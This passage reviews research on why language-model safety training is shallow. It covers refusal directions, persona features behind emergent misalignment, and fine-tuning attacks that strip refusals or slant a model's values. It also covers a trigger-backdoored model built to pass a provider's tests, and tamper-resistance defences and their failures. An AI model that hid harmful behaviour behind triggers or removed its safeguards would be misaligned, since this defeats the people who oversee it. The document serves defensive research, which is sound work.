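The shallowness of safety training found in 2024 comes from common training methods, and a developer may be able to reduce it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order of the training data and measured how strongly the resulting models suppressed unsafe text. Averaged across three models, suppression between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer was 2.7 times as strong as with standard training.

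### A direction for refusing

The network represents the text at each point as a list of numbers, which can be pictured as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is a particular combination of those numbers. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a direction that largely controlled refusal in each of 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Erasing it sharply reduced refusals of 100 harmful requests. Strengthening it made the models refuse harmless requests, and one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

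Later studies found that refusal has a more complicated structure. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety and refusals of unclear requests, and found a distinct direction for each. But steering a model along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The study attributes this to a shared core, with additional components that affect the style of the refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in several languages, reviews work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that can control refusal, and by Zhao and colleagues, who separated a model's representation of a request as harmful from its tendency to refuse. The word "single" in Arditi and colleagues' title is too strong, but refusal still depends on a small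 part of a model's internal activity.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, looked for the same concentration in the weights. They measured how sensitive a model's refusals are to small changes in its weights, and how much of that sensitivity lies along the strongest direction in each part of the network. The strongest direction accounted for 49% of the sensitivity for refusals and 27% for answers to science questions. After they fine-tuned a safety-trained model on 100 harmless examples, the sensitivity of refusals in one component of the last layer rose 11-fold, compared with 1.2-fold for science answers.

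The fine-tuned model still produced an internal signal for refusing. When the researchers translated its activity into words layer by layer, refusing words became more likely in the later layers, as they had before fine-tuning, but complying words now became even more likely. This suggests that fine-tuning overrode the model's tendency to refuse without erasing the signal behind it. Copying the last layer's activity from the original model into the fine-tuned one restored 97% of the original preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence, because a model computes its next word directly from the last layer, so copying that layer would restore almost any behaviour.

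### Characters learned in pretraining

A narrow mechanism for refusing can explain why refusals are easy to remove, but not why training on bad car-maintenance advice made GPT-4o suggest robbing a bank. Wang and colleagues looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity into features, in this case 2.1 million, only a few of which are active at once. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most in the misaligned models, turned each one up and down, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

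The most influential feature responded to pretraining text in which morally questionable characters speak, and the researchers named it the toxic persona. Several other features responded to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice. Turning up the toxic persona feature made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

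Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many characters in pretraining, some of them unpleasant. If the training answers are all bad advice, strengthening an unpleasant character makes those answers more probable and so reduces the training penalty. The character's other habits are strengthened too, and they show up on subjects the training didn't cover. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar persona features in four open-weight models. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and adjusting features in misaligned models brought the rates back to nearly normal. The team searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

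This could also explain why a model doesn't learn to give bad advice on only one subject. According to Zhang and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues showed in 2026 that training reaches the general solution much more easily than the narrow one, judged by efficiency and stability. Intuitively, a model that is careless about everything doesn't have to learn to tell finance from other subjects.

The persona account is incomplete. Each bad dataset that Wang and colleagues used produced its own mixture of misbehaviour, and no single feature reproduced any of those mixtures. The researchers say they have a limited understanding of how features relate to behaviour. The features that they and Vetter's team studied also concern villainy and mockery, and a political outlook may not work the same way. However, work by Kim and colleagues, cited in *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues,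 2025), provides some evidence that models represent political stance along identifiable directions.

### The symmetry argument

These mechanisms give the worry about cheap value replacement a more exact form, which one can call the symmetry argument:

1. The training procedure has no term for whether an answer is good.
2. Pretraining has given the model the material for bad values as well as good ones.
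3. Selecting either takes about the same number of examples.
4. Either set of values, once selected, is equally deep and lasts equally long.

If all four claims are true, any method that makes it easy to align a model makes it just as easy to give the model the opposite values. The formula for imitation and Liu and colleagues' experiment with reversed scores support the claim about the training procedure. The claim about pretraining has good support for values that are common in writing, since researchers have found villain characters inside the models and traced them to web text.

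The claim about equal numbers of examples has much less support. In the closest test, Maiya and colleagues used one procedure to give three small open-weight models 11 different characters. One character had a deep love for all living beings, one put the flourishing of humanity first, and one hid malice in seemingly helpful advice. The others differed mostly in manner, such as being poetic or sarcastic. The researchers wrote roughly ten first-person statements for each character. A larger model played the character to produce preferred answers, and the model in training then wrote 12,000 reflections and conversations in character as further training data.

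Asking a model to describe its own personality is unreliable, so Maiya and colleagues had each model choose one of two traits to adopt without naming its choice, and a judge identified the trait from the model's answer. They repeated this 25,000 times with about 150 traits and ranked the traits by how often the model preferred them. Before training, the rankings of the three models had an average correlation of 0.44. After training for the loving character, it was 0.87, so the models' preferences had become much more alike. Training for the malicious character had the opposite effect to training for the two benevolent ones, making the models more argumentative and less remorseful.

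The characters also persisted under some pressure. The researchers had an untrained model answer first, in its usual helpful style, and then asked the trained model to continue. A classifier that guessed the character from the second answer scored between 0.86 and 0.95 out of 1, depending on the model. But these scores are averages over all 11 characters, so they don't show whether malice persists as well as love.

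A Llama model's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 67% to 54% with the malicious character, but only to 65% with the loving one. The malicious character's defining statements included instructions to give misleading information, so its wrong answers may have been part of the role rather than a sign of lost ability. The Qwen model lost less than a point on the same test.

The same steps can install opposed characters in the same model, at least when each has more than 12,000 training texts. Nobody varied the amount of data to find the minimum for each character, so the claim that good and bad values need equally few examples is still an inference.

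### Springing back towards pretraining

Even if two sets of values cost the same to install, one might wear off sooner. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that fine-tuned models are elastic, meaning that further training tends to return them to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. Their theory treats a model as a program for compressing text, since a model that predicts a text well can also store it in fewer bits. A model of limited size can't compress everything equally well, so it gives priority to the largest body of text it has learned from. When new training disturbs the model, its fit to each earlier dataset worsens in inverse proportion to that dataset's size:

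|Dᵢ| · ΔKLᵢ ≈ the same value for every dataset i

|Dᵢ| is the size of dataset i, and ΔKLᵢ is how much further the model's predictions have moved from that dataset. Ji and colleagues compare this to springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches a weak spring further than a stiff one. If the alignment data is a thousandth the size of the pretraining data, a disturbance moves the model about a thousand times as far from the alignment data as from the pretraining data, up to a constant factor.

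The theory assumes that the probabilities of different texts follow a particular heavy-tailed distribution, and that the model learns all the datasets together, whereas in practice fine-tuning comes last. These are strong assumptions, so the experiments are more informative than the proof.

In one experiment, Ji and colleagues saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning and trained each on the answers of the others. Training toward an earlier version produced a lower training loss than training toward a later one in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. Some of the differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721.

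A second experiment tested how models revert to their earlier behaviour. The researchers trained pretrained models on 1,000 to 10,000 good examples and then on 100 to 2,000 bad ones. The examples were positive and negative film reviews in one version of the task, and safe and unsafe conversations in the other. Models that had seen more good examples behaved better at first, but they deteriorated faster when trained on the bad ones and ended up worse than models that had seen fewer. The initial decline was steeper in larger models and in those with more pretraining, and then it levelled off.

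Ji and colleagues report the most important test of the symmetry argument in an appendix. They reversed the order, training models first on negative film reviews and then on positive ones, and the models again reverted. Elasticity therefore doesn't protect behaviour because it is good or bad. But the reversed test used only film reviews, and pretraining text presumably contains plenty of both positive and negative ones. Nobody has shown the same symmetry for safety or political values.

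A pretrained model rarely refuses, so removing a chat model's refusals moves it towards its pretrained behaviour. Installing an unusual ideology moves the model away from that behaviour, and by Ji and colleagues' reasoning, later training on something else should make it drift back. The same would apply to an extreme form of benevolence.

Other results fit the theory less well. Guo and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 extra safety training before fine-tuning it on 100 harmless examples. The version with 256 extra safety examples went on to answer 86% of harmful requests, while the version with 10,000 answered 60% and the model with no extra training answered 75%. The larger safety dataset therefore didn't make the later fall in safety worse in this experiment. Guo and colleagues' models had already been through the developer's safety training, while Ji and colleagues started from pretrained ones,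 which may explain the difference.

Zhang and colleagues' results also test whether narrow bad training simply returns a model to its pretrained state. If it did, the fine-tuned model should do badly on the same questions as the pretrained one. On two large sets of questions, the average correlation between the fine-tuned and pretrained models' harmlessness scores was only about 0.3, which would account for roughly 9% of the variation. The training data must contribute much of the rest, so narrow bad training does more than remove a model's alignment.

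Elasticity also implies that values installed with very few examples should be fragile, whoever installed them. Wang and colleagues found something like this when they retrained a GPT-4o model that 6,000 examples of insecure code had made misaligned. About 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%, and a similar number of examples of good health advice reduced it to 0.5%. Some bad behaviour remained on a wider set of tests, and the researchers warn that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to reverse. This fragility helps a firm that fine-tunes a misaligned model on clean data, but not people who use the model as it is.

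### Removing a habit and building one

One objection to the symmetry argument is that breaking something is easier than making it. Guo and colleagues' experiments partly support this. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 6% to 75% in a Llama 3.1 model and from 7% to 64% in a Qwen model. Scores on a general knowledge test fell much less, from 69% to 55% for Llama and from 74% to 70% for Qwen. Choosing the harmless examples that conflicted least with safety training reduced the damage to the Llama model, but it still answered more than half of the harmful requests.

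These results come from training all the weights, and refusals are not always this easy to lose by accident. With a low-rank adapter, the Llama model answered only 2% of the harmful requests after training on 100 harmless examples, although it answered 45% after 5,000.

Restoring refusals took just as few examples. Ten safety examples brought the rate of harmful answers back to zero after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. Even without further training, starting the answer with a refusal phrase reduced the rate from 86% to 35% in one Llama model and from 60% to 2% in another. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) used a single safety example to repair models trained on 100 harmful ones. Results varied by only one or two percentage points depending on which model had written the safety example.

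Such repairs need few examples because the model had already learned to refuse and still recognises harmful requests. They don't show how many examples it takes to teach refusal in the first place. LIMA's 13 examples gave a pretrained model only a patchy tendency to refuse, which suggests that teaching refusal takes more examples than restoring it, but LIMA was not designed to find the minimum.

The difference between removing refusals and replacing values is probably larger. A random set of harmless instructions can damage refusals because they depend on such a small part of the model that many different changes to the weights will disturb them. A random set seems unlikely to produce a consistent Marxist or nationalist, so someone who wants a particular outlook has to write examples that point towards it. This is an inference from the mechanism, and the difference depends more on how precisely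 the examples are chosen than on how many there are, since the 200 economics answers that Graham and colleagues used were enough to shift GPT-4.1 on many other subjects.

Bad values also aren't necessarily easier to install than good ones. An attacker who wants a model without scruples only has to remove them, which is easier, but one who wants a persuasive advocate for a cause has to train in something new, as a developer does.

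### Values that are rare in pretraining

Solaiman and Dennison warned that values which are rare in the pretraining text might be harder to install, but they did not test this. Later evidence is consistent with their warning but does not confirm it. The features that Vetter and colleagues traced led back to villains, who are common in fiction. Maiya and colleagues' characters are also familiar types, so their success is weak evidence that the ethics of a small religious community or a newly invented moral code would be as easy to install. The political experiments concentrated on positions in American politics, which English-language text covers in great detail. No study seems to have measured both how common a set of values is in a model's pretraining text and how many examples are needed to install it.

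If the relation holds, how hard a set of values is to install would depend on how much people have written from that point of view, and moral quality would matter only where it happens to go with popularity. This would work against minority cultures that want a model to reflect their values. It would also offer little protection against racism or conspiracy theories, which are plentiful online, though some harmful outlooks would still be hard to install because they are obscure.

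Carefully written examples might install even values that are rare in the training data. An author could use the examples to explain an unfamiliar moral code, give the reasons for it, and apply it to hard cases. A model that understands explanations might not need to have seen the code before. This would take more text and skill than eliciting a stock character, and would be more like teaching the model new values than selecting ones it had already learned.

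### From stated opinions to actions

The last objection is that a model's stated opinions may have little influence on what it does as an agent, because its actions also depend on its instructions, the results of earlier steps and what its developer rewarded when training it for such tasks.

Maiya and colleagues cite a finding by Han and colleagues that giving a model a personality through its prompt mainly changed how it described itself and had less effect on its behaviour. Their own test of preferred traits doesn't rely on self-description, but it covers only how answers are written, and they left agent tasks to later work. Training on the advice conversations that Kutasov and colleagues used did improve Claude's behaviour in simulations where it could act, but that dataset was far larger than a few hundred answers.

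If a model's actions did not match its stated opinions, that gap would limit few-example training equally whether the aim was to align the model or to corrupt it. A developer who trained an agent on 200 thoughtful answers could not assume that it would act on them, and neither could an extremist who used 200 extremist answers.

### The missing experiment

A direct test of the symmetry argument would install two opposed sets of values in copies of the same model, using training sets that answer the same questions and match in the number, length and quality of their examples. Graham and colleagues' economics experiments come close, but they used one main dataset size and did not test how long the new opinions lasted. Maiya and colleagues installed opposed characters with large datasets, but also did not test whether those characters persisted under further training.

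The experiment would need several dataset sizes, perhaps 10, 100 and 1,000 examples, to find how many each set of values needs to take hold. Testers would measure depth by asking about unrelated subjects, trying to talk the model out of its position and giving it decisions to make as an agent. They would measure persistence by training every copy on the same neutral material and recording how much it took to remove the new values. Another copy, trained only on neutral answers from the start, would show how much of the change came from fine-tuning itself, as Graham and colleagues' balanced set did.

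The choice of starting model would affect the answer. An aligned chat model already leans towards its developer's values, so a dataset that agrees with them has an advantage. A pretrained model would give a fairer but less realistic comparison. The choice of values matters too. Two positions that are equally common in the pretraining text might be equally easy to install, and the experimenters could mistake that for a general rule unless they also tried a pair in which one position was rare.

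## Attempts to make models resist harmful retraining

Because fine-tuning works with any content, a developer's own training does not protect a model from whoever trains it next. Researchers have therefore tried to make some kinds of retraining fail, or at least cost more. No defence can stop an attacker with unlimited money, who could train a new model from scratch, so a claim of tamper resistance means little unless it specifies the attacker's budget. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, compare this to safe ratings, one of which certifies only that a safe will withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

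An attacker's budget includes data, computation and training steps. A step is one update of the weights, made after the model has processed a batch of examples. The attacker also has to keep the model useful, and so does the defender. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that overwriting the weights with noise would make a safeguard very hard to remove and the model useless. One can put these conditions together as the worst harm an attacker can get for a budget b:

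H(b) = the largest harm(a(θ)) over all attacks a with cost(a) ≤ b and usefulness(a(θ)) ≥ 0.9 · usefulness(θ)

Here θ is the released weights, a(θ) is the weights after the attack, and the attacker accepts losing up to a tenth of the model's usefulness. A good defence keeps H low even when b is large. Testers can only try some of the possible attacks, so they always measure a lower bound on H, and a defence can look strong because nobody has attacked it well. *TamperTest*, a testing framework, measures the model throughout retraining, because testing only before and after can't distinguish a safeguard that fails immediately from one that lasts almost until the end.

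### When a company runs the training

A company that fine-tunes models for customers can check the customers' data, alter the training and test the resulting model. In their 2023 study, Qi and colleagues tried all three against the kind of harmful examples that had removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals.

They first ran three existing moderation tools on their 100 harmful examples. The tools flagged between 4% and 17% of the requests and between 17% and 27% of the answers, and OpenAI's own screening of fine-tuning data let all 100 examples through. GPT-4 gave all of them the top harmfulness score, so a stricter screen was possible even then. But that screen would have missed the ten examples that taught obedience without harmful content. In general, people who know that a company screens its data can find training sets that pass. Screening also requires the company to read its customers' data,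 which some customers will not want.

The team then mixed examples of safe behaviour into the harmful training set.

| Safe examples added to 100 harmful ones | Harmfulness rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 91.8% |
| 10 | 72.1% |
| 50 | 26.4% |
| 100 | 23.0% |

Adding ten safe examples to the obedience examples reduced the rate of harmful responses from 87.3% to 13.0%. Adding 250 to a set of ordinary instructions reduced it from 31.8% to 21.8%, and adding 1,000 brought no further improvement. All these models remained less safe than the original GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose rate on the first test was 1.8%. Qi and colleagues had expected this, because the original model's safety came from reward training on human feedback, while the added examples only gave the models refusals to imitate.

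Finally, a company can test the finished model and decline to serve it if it fails. To show the limits of such a test, the researchers trained a model to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Its harmfulness rate was 63.3% with the trigger and 4.2% without it, low enough that the model could seem only slightly less safe than the original.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) sort defences by when they act. They observe that defences that intervene during fine-tuning or repair the model afterwards require a provider who controls the process. People who have downloaded the weights can skip these defences, so the developer of an open-weight model has to build the defence into the weights before release.

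### Rehearsing the attack

Tamirisa and colleagues' method, called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), does this by practising against simulated attackers. It starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard and then repeats a loop with two parts. In the inner part, a simulated attacker fine-tunes the model for 64 steps. In the outer part, the defender measures how safe the attacked version is, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would do less damage. The objective is

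minimise over θ:  λ₁ · E[ L_safety(a(θ)) ] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

where a(θ) is the model after a simulated attack and E is the average over the attacks used in training. L_safety is low when the attacked model is still safe. L_retain is low when the defended model predicts ordinary text well and its internal activity on that text stays close to what it was before. The two λs set the balance between resistance and usefulness. Working out exactly how each original weight affects a model 64 steps later may not be feasible, so the method treats the attacker's changes as a fixed addition to the weights and applies the correction for the attacked model to the original.

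The choice of L_safety was crucial. Earlier work had tried to maximise the attacker's training error. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to make the error rise sharply for the first few steps, after which the attacker's training recovered. It worked better to train the attacked model to be as uncertain as possible about the next word of a dangerous text. With that objective, the simulated attacks eventually failed from start to finish.

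The main test used multiple-choice questions about specialist knowledge that is harmless in itself but close to what someone would need for biological, chemical or cyber attacks. Random guessing would give a score of 25%. The table shows the accuracy of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters after harmful retraining, averaged over up to 26 retraining attacks, most of them 500 steps long.

| Subject | No defence | TAR, before attacks | TAR, after attacks |
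|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

After the same attacks, models with other defences returned to 61% to 66% accuracy in biology. TAR reduced accuracy on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points.

In its developers' own tests, TAR protected refusal, a trained habit, far less well than it suppressed knowledge. After five fine-tuning attacks, the defended model gave harmful answers in 63.9% of attempts to get them, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model, and its conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3.

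### Turning harmful representations into noise

*Representation Noising* (2024), by Rosati and colleagues, introduced RepNoise, a method that tries to destroy the information inside the network that an attacker would build on. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes its three training goals: making the model worse at predicting harmful answers, keeping it good at harmless tasks, and making its internal activity resemble random noise when it processes harmful text. The training works layer by layer so that no layer keeps usable information that fine-tuning could restore.

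RepNoise's developers reported that a Llama-2 model defended with the method still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. They acknowledged that more aggressive fine-tuning could break the defence, and found that its quality depended heavily on the number of samples used to build it.

### Running the same attacks again

In their 2024 study of durability, Qi and colleagues re-tested both defences using the developers' released models and, for RepNoise, the developers' code and data. That code always presented the training examples in the same order, so repeating an attack gave the same result. The researchers shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. In two of the three original configurations, the worst run left the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended Llama-2.

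They tested TAR the same way, repeating three of its developers' attacks five times each. The developers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third brought biology accuracy back to about 45%. In the re-test, the best run of each attack exceeded 60%, close to the undefended model's score. The developers' figures fell within the range of the new results, so the developers had reported their results accurately. But an attacker can train five times and keep the best model, so H is defined as a maximum, not an average.

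Small changes to the training set-up made the attacks succeed more consistently. Part of TAR's strength came from making the start of retraining unstable, and an attacker can avoid that instability. An early version of the TAR model scored at chance on biology questions in their standard format but above 45% when testers put the same questions in the model's usual chat format, so the knowledge had not necessarily gone. The developers found that biology texts had accidentally been included in the material the model was supposed to retain. They released a corrected version without this weakness, but it often answered basic questions, such as what microbiology is, with nonsense.

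The side effects went well beyond biology. The model's score in school mathematics fell from 74.4% to 4.8% after the correction. Training against one kind of misuse had also apparently weakened some of the model's ordinary refusals, as its harmfulness rate on the list of prohibited uses from the 2023 study rose from 4.3% to 18.8%.

The pattern extends beyond these two methods. According to Casper and colleagues, developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, while the best defences tested by outsiders last only several hundred training steps. Some of that gap comes from the different units, since a single step can use dozens of examples. But TAR's developers also lowered a claim measured in steps, from resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps to "hundreds of steps" in the revised version of their paper.

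Qi and colleagues still see some value in such defences, which may make attacks harder in some cases and could protect against accidental damage from ordinary fine-tuning. But they object to broad claims of durability based on tests against a narrow set of attacks.

### Twenty-one models and nine kinds of tampering

Hossain and colleagues designed TamperBench to make such tests comparable. They subjected 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters to nine kinds of tampering. Most used harmful fine-tuning data, two used harmless data, and one altered the model's internal activity without changing its weights. For each model and attack, the researchers ran 40 trials with different settings. They kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. An automatic grader rated harm from 0 to 1, according to whether an answer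 complied and how specific and convincing it was.

Every model had a worst-case score above 0.74, and the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. These figures are more meaningful because the search limited how much ability a model could lose. Without the limit, a search for maximum harm sometimes picked a badly damaged model. One version of Qwen3, for example, fell from 59% to 18% on the knowledge test.

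Five of the 21 models were versions of one Llama 3 model that other teams had hardened against attack. TAR did best, lowering the worst-case score by 0.12, but before any tampering it scored only 0.18 on the knowledge test, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, though some came from ignoring the required answer format. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models. On the two that a developer had already fine-tuned, four of the defences left the average harm score within 0.04 of the undefended level. Two others nearly destroyed the Llama models' knowledge scores without preventing most of the harm.

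The defences did better against a weaker attack. One attack ran for only 64 steps with 2% harmful data, which is closer to what might happen if a firm carelessly assembled its training data. After some tuning, a defence called Booster cut the harm score of a Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07, and a version of TAR cut a Llama model's from 0.39 to 0.22. Against the full-strength attack, the same tuned defences left scores of at least 0.82. Developers therefore have more reason to use these defences if they mainly fear accidents than if they fear a determined attacker.

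The two larger models tested were no more resistant to harmful fine-tuning than their smaller counterparts. With 64 examples, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the smaller Qwen model.

Attackers may not need to retrain a defended model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested simple, well-known methods that involve no training. These raised the share of harmful requests that defended models answered from typically under 10% to between 16% and 96%. TAR held up better than the other defence in the study. Kuo and colleagues argue that the defences are designed as if an attacker had to teach the model something, when the model has already learned a great deal of harmful material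 in pretraining. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a workshop paper, likewise calls resistance to harmful fine-tuning an incomplete notion of tamper resistance.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

If defenses fail because models still contain what the attacker wants, a developer could make sure the models never learn it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, with and without material related to biological weapons.

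The researchers filtered the pretraining text in two stages to save computation. They first flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms, and kept the remaining 92% or so of the text without further checks. A small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, then judged the flagged documents. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model. For the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document, including a good deal of harmless biology.

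O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with the same biology questions that TAR's developers had used. A model can score 46% on these by always choosing the longest answer, so they removed the 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43.2% and the two filtered ones scored 34.7% and 33.9%. When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered ones did no better than chance. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

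They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of biology papers covering the missing material. The filtered models resisted for more than ten times as long as models given defences after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that, much like RepNoise, scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful text.

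When the researchers gave a filtered model a paper's abstract, it could still answer questions about the contents, so a model that can search the web may not need to remember much. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but retraining the models and also giving them the text overcame the defenses of every model tested. The researchers also tried teaching models false biology, on the theory that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance. This brought no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores.

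Ten thousand steps is a lot compared with what the other defences withstood, but it isn't much of an obstacle. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors. A forum post titled *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* puts the likely cost at about $200, and Casper and colleagues think attacks of thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more.

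They hope instead that a scarcity of data will hinder attackers. The test questions and document collections from which they took their biology papers cost more than $200,000 to produce, even for fairly harmless topics. Teaching a model dangerous procedures would require experts to write or collect the material, which might be harder still. This seems the most promising basis for tamper resistance so far, because the attacker must supply the expertise that the model lacks. Nobody has shown how well it works on the largest models, which may learn more from each document, and one attempt at filtering for OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective.

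### Can filtering keep out unwanted values?

Filtering pretraining data has been much less successful at shaping models' behaviour than at limiting their knowledge of biology. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies, by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, that filtered out toxic and other harmful text. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate with hostile prompts than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues also tested some of Maini's models and found that the filtered ones did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning any better.

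They suggest that the difference depends on how much knowledge the model needs. A laboratory procedure consists of precise facts that appear in few documents, and a model that was never trained on those documents can't infer the facts from more general text. Toxicity, attempting to comply with a harmful request, and "aligning with a particular set of principles" don't require such knowledge. The idea is speculative, as they acknowledge, but it fits the evidence that small datasets work by drawing on what a model has already learned.

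If the explanation is right, filtering pretraining data can do little to prevent value replacement. A developer who wanted a model that nobody could make partisan would have to remove partisan writing from the pretraining text, and with it much of what people have written about history, law, economics and religion. The model would then be bad at explaining politics and perhaps at recognizing propaganda. An attacker could still get around the filter by explaining the missing outlook in the training examples. A biology filter is harder to undo because the data an attacker needs is scarce, but writing 200 opinionated answers takes no rare expertise, and a stronger model can do it.

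TAR and RepNoise have a different difficulty with values, because both need examples of the harm they are meant to prevent. A developer would have to decide in advance which outlooks to guard against and collect texts expressing each. The defended model must also still allow ordinary fine-tuning so that people can adapt it to their own purposes. A defence strict enough to block training on something like Graham and colleagues' slanted economics answers would probably block training on many legitimate datasets too.

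These are arguments about what the defences would do, because the people who developed and re-tested them measured knowledge of dangerous subjects and compliance with harmful requests, and did not try to give a defended model new political or moral views. The nearest evidence is TAR's result for refusal, which is also a disposition. The defence lowered the attackers' average success rate by less than nine percentage points.

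## How much risk altered open-weight models add

The available defences only make retraining more expensive, so the developer of an open-weight model has to assume that someone will alter it. The added risk depends on what people can do with the altered copy that they couldn't do before.

### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call this difference marginal risk. They mean the extra risk of deliberate misuse that open models create beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. As a formula,

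marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

People can disagree about the answer because they have different baselines in mind. "Without it" could mean a world with only web search, a world with the models already available, or one in which the developer offers the same model through a website and keeps the weights. Kapoor and colleagues borrow from computer security to break the analysis into six steps:

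1. Name the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist already, both technical and legal.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to that risk despite those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could build new defences.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They judged the marginal risk low for software that searches automatically for security flaws, because attackers had long had such tools, nobody had shown that criminals were successfully using open models for this, and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had already used open models to make vast numbers of these images, and could fine-tune a model to depict a particular person and run it on a phone or laptop.

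They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of them incomplete. On their own, those studies didn't show that open models had increased the risk, though they weren't necessarily wrong. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with such baselines.

The framework's developers acknowledge that it doesn't weigh the risks of a release against its benefits and can't cover threats that nobody has thought of.

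### A model without refusals

Suppose a developer releases a new open-weight language model and someone removes its refusals. The added risk depends on how people use the model, because a fraudster who wants convincing emails needs different things from it than a group that wants a biological weapon.

The existing risk includes every unrestricted model that people can already download. Casper and colleagues report thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. A new open-weight model therefore adds risk only if, without its refusals, it is more capable, cheaper or easier to run than those. What the model can do without refusals matters more than how easily they can be removed.

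Defences also differ by type of misuse. Email filters can catch a scam whether a person or a model wrote it. For biological weapons, Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 in which language models were not significantly better than the internet as a source of the information an attacker would need, and they add that information may not be the main obstacle. But the models in those studies are now far out of date, and by July 2025 OpenAI was treating one of its closed products as capable of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. The first open-weight model to reach that level would add considerable risk, because removing its refusals would cost very little.

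### A slanted assistant for the public

Suppose a political movement fine-tunes an open-weight model on a few hundred answers that favour its views, then offers the result to the public as a neutral assistant. People who use it for help with homework or tax forms are also exposed to its political slant.

This threat existed before open-weight models. Partisan media are old, and a developer can slant its own model, as DeepSeek did. The movement could also use an older open-weight model, which would probably do nearly as well as the newest because political argument requires no rare knowledge. So a new release adds little to this threat, even if the threat is serious.

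Open weights affect the defences more. A company that hosts a closed model can close the movement's account, but nobody can do that to a movement that runs its own copy. New defences would also be hard to build. Testers could compare the assistant's answers with those of other models, but they would need many questions to detect a slight slant, and might miss one that appears only in response to a trigger. The largest uncertainties are how many people would use the assistant and how much it would change their minds.

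Kapoor and colleagues also count the power to change a model's values among the benefits of open models. Developers of closed models alone decide what behaviour is acceptable, whereas open weights let other people decide differently. If that is a benefit, the main wrong in this example is the movement's claim to be neutral. A church could openly use the same method to offer an assistant with its own moral outlook, and many people would see no harm in it.

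### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to measure marginal risk before it released the open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that developers had usually reported how often the released version of a model refused unsafe requests, although a determined attacker would alter it first. They therefore used malicious fine-tuning on the larger of the two gpt-oss models. To estimate the worst case, they assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialised data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. That budget is far larger than those of the few-example studies.

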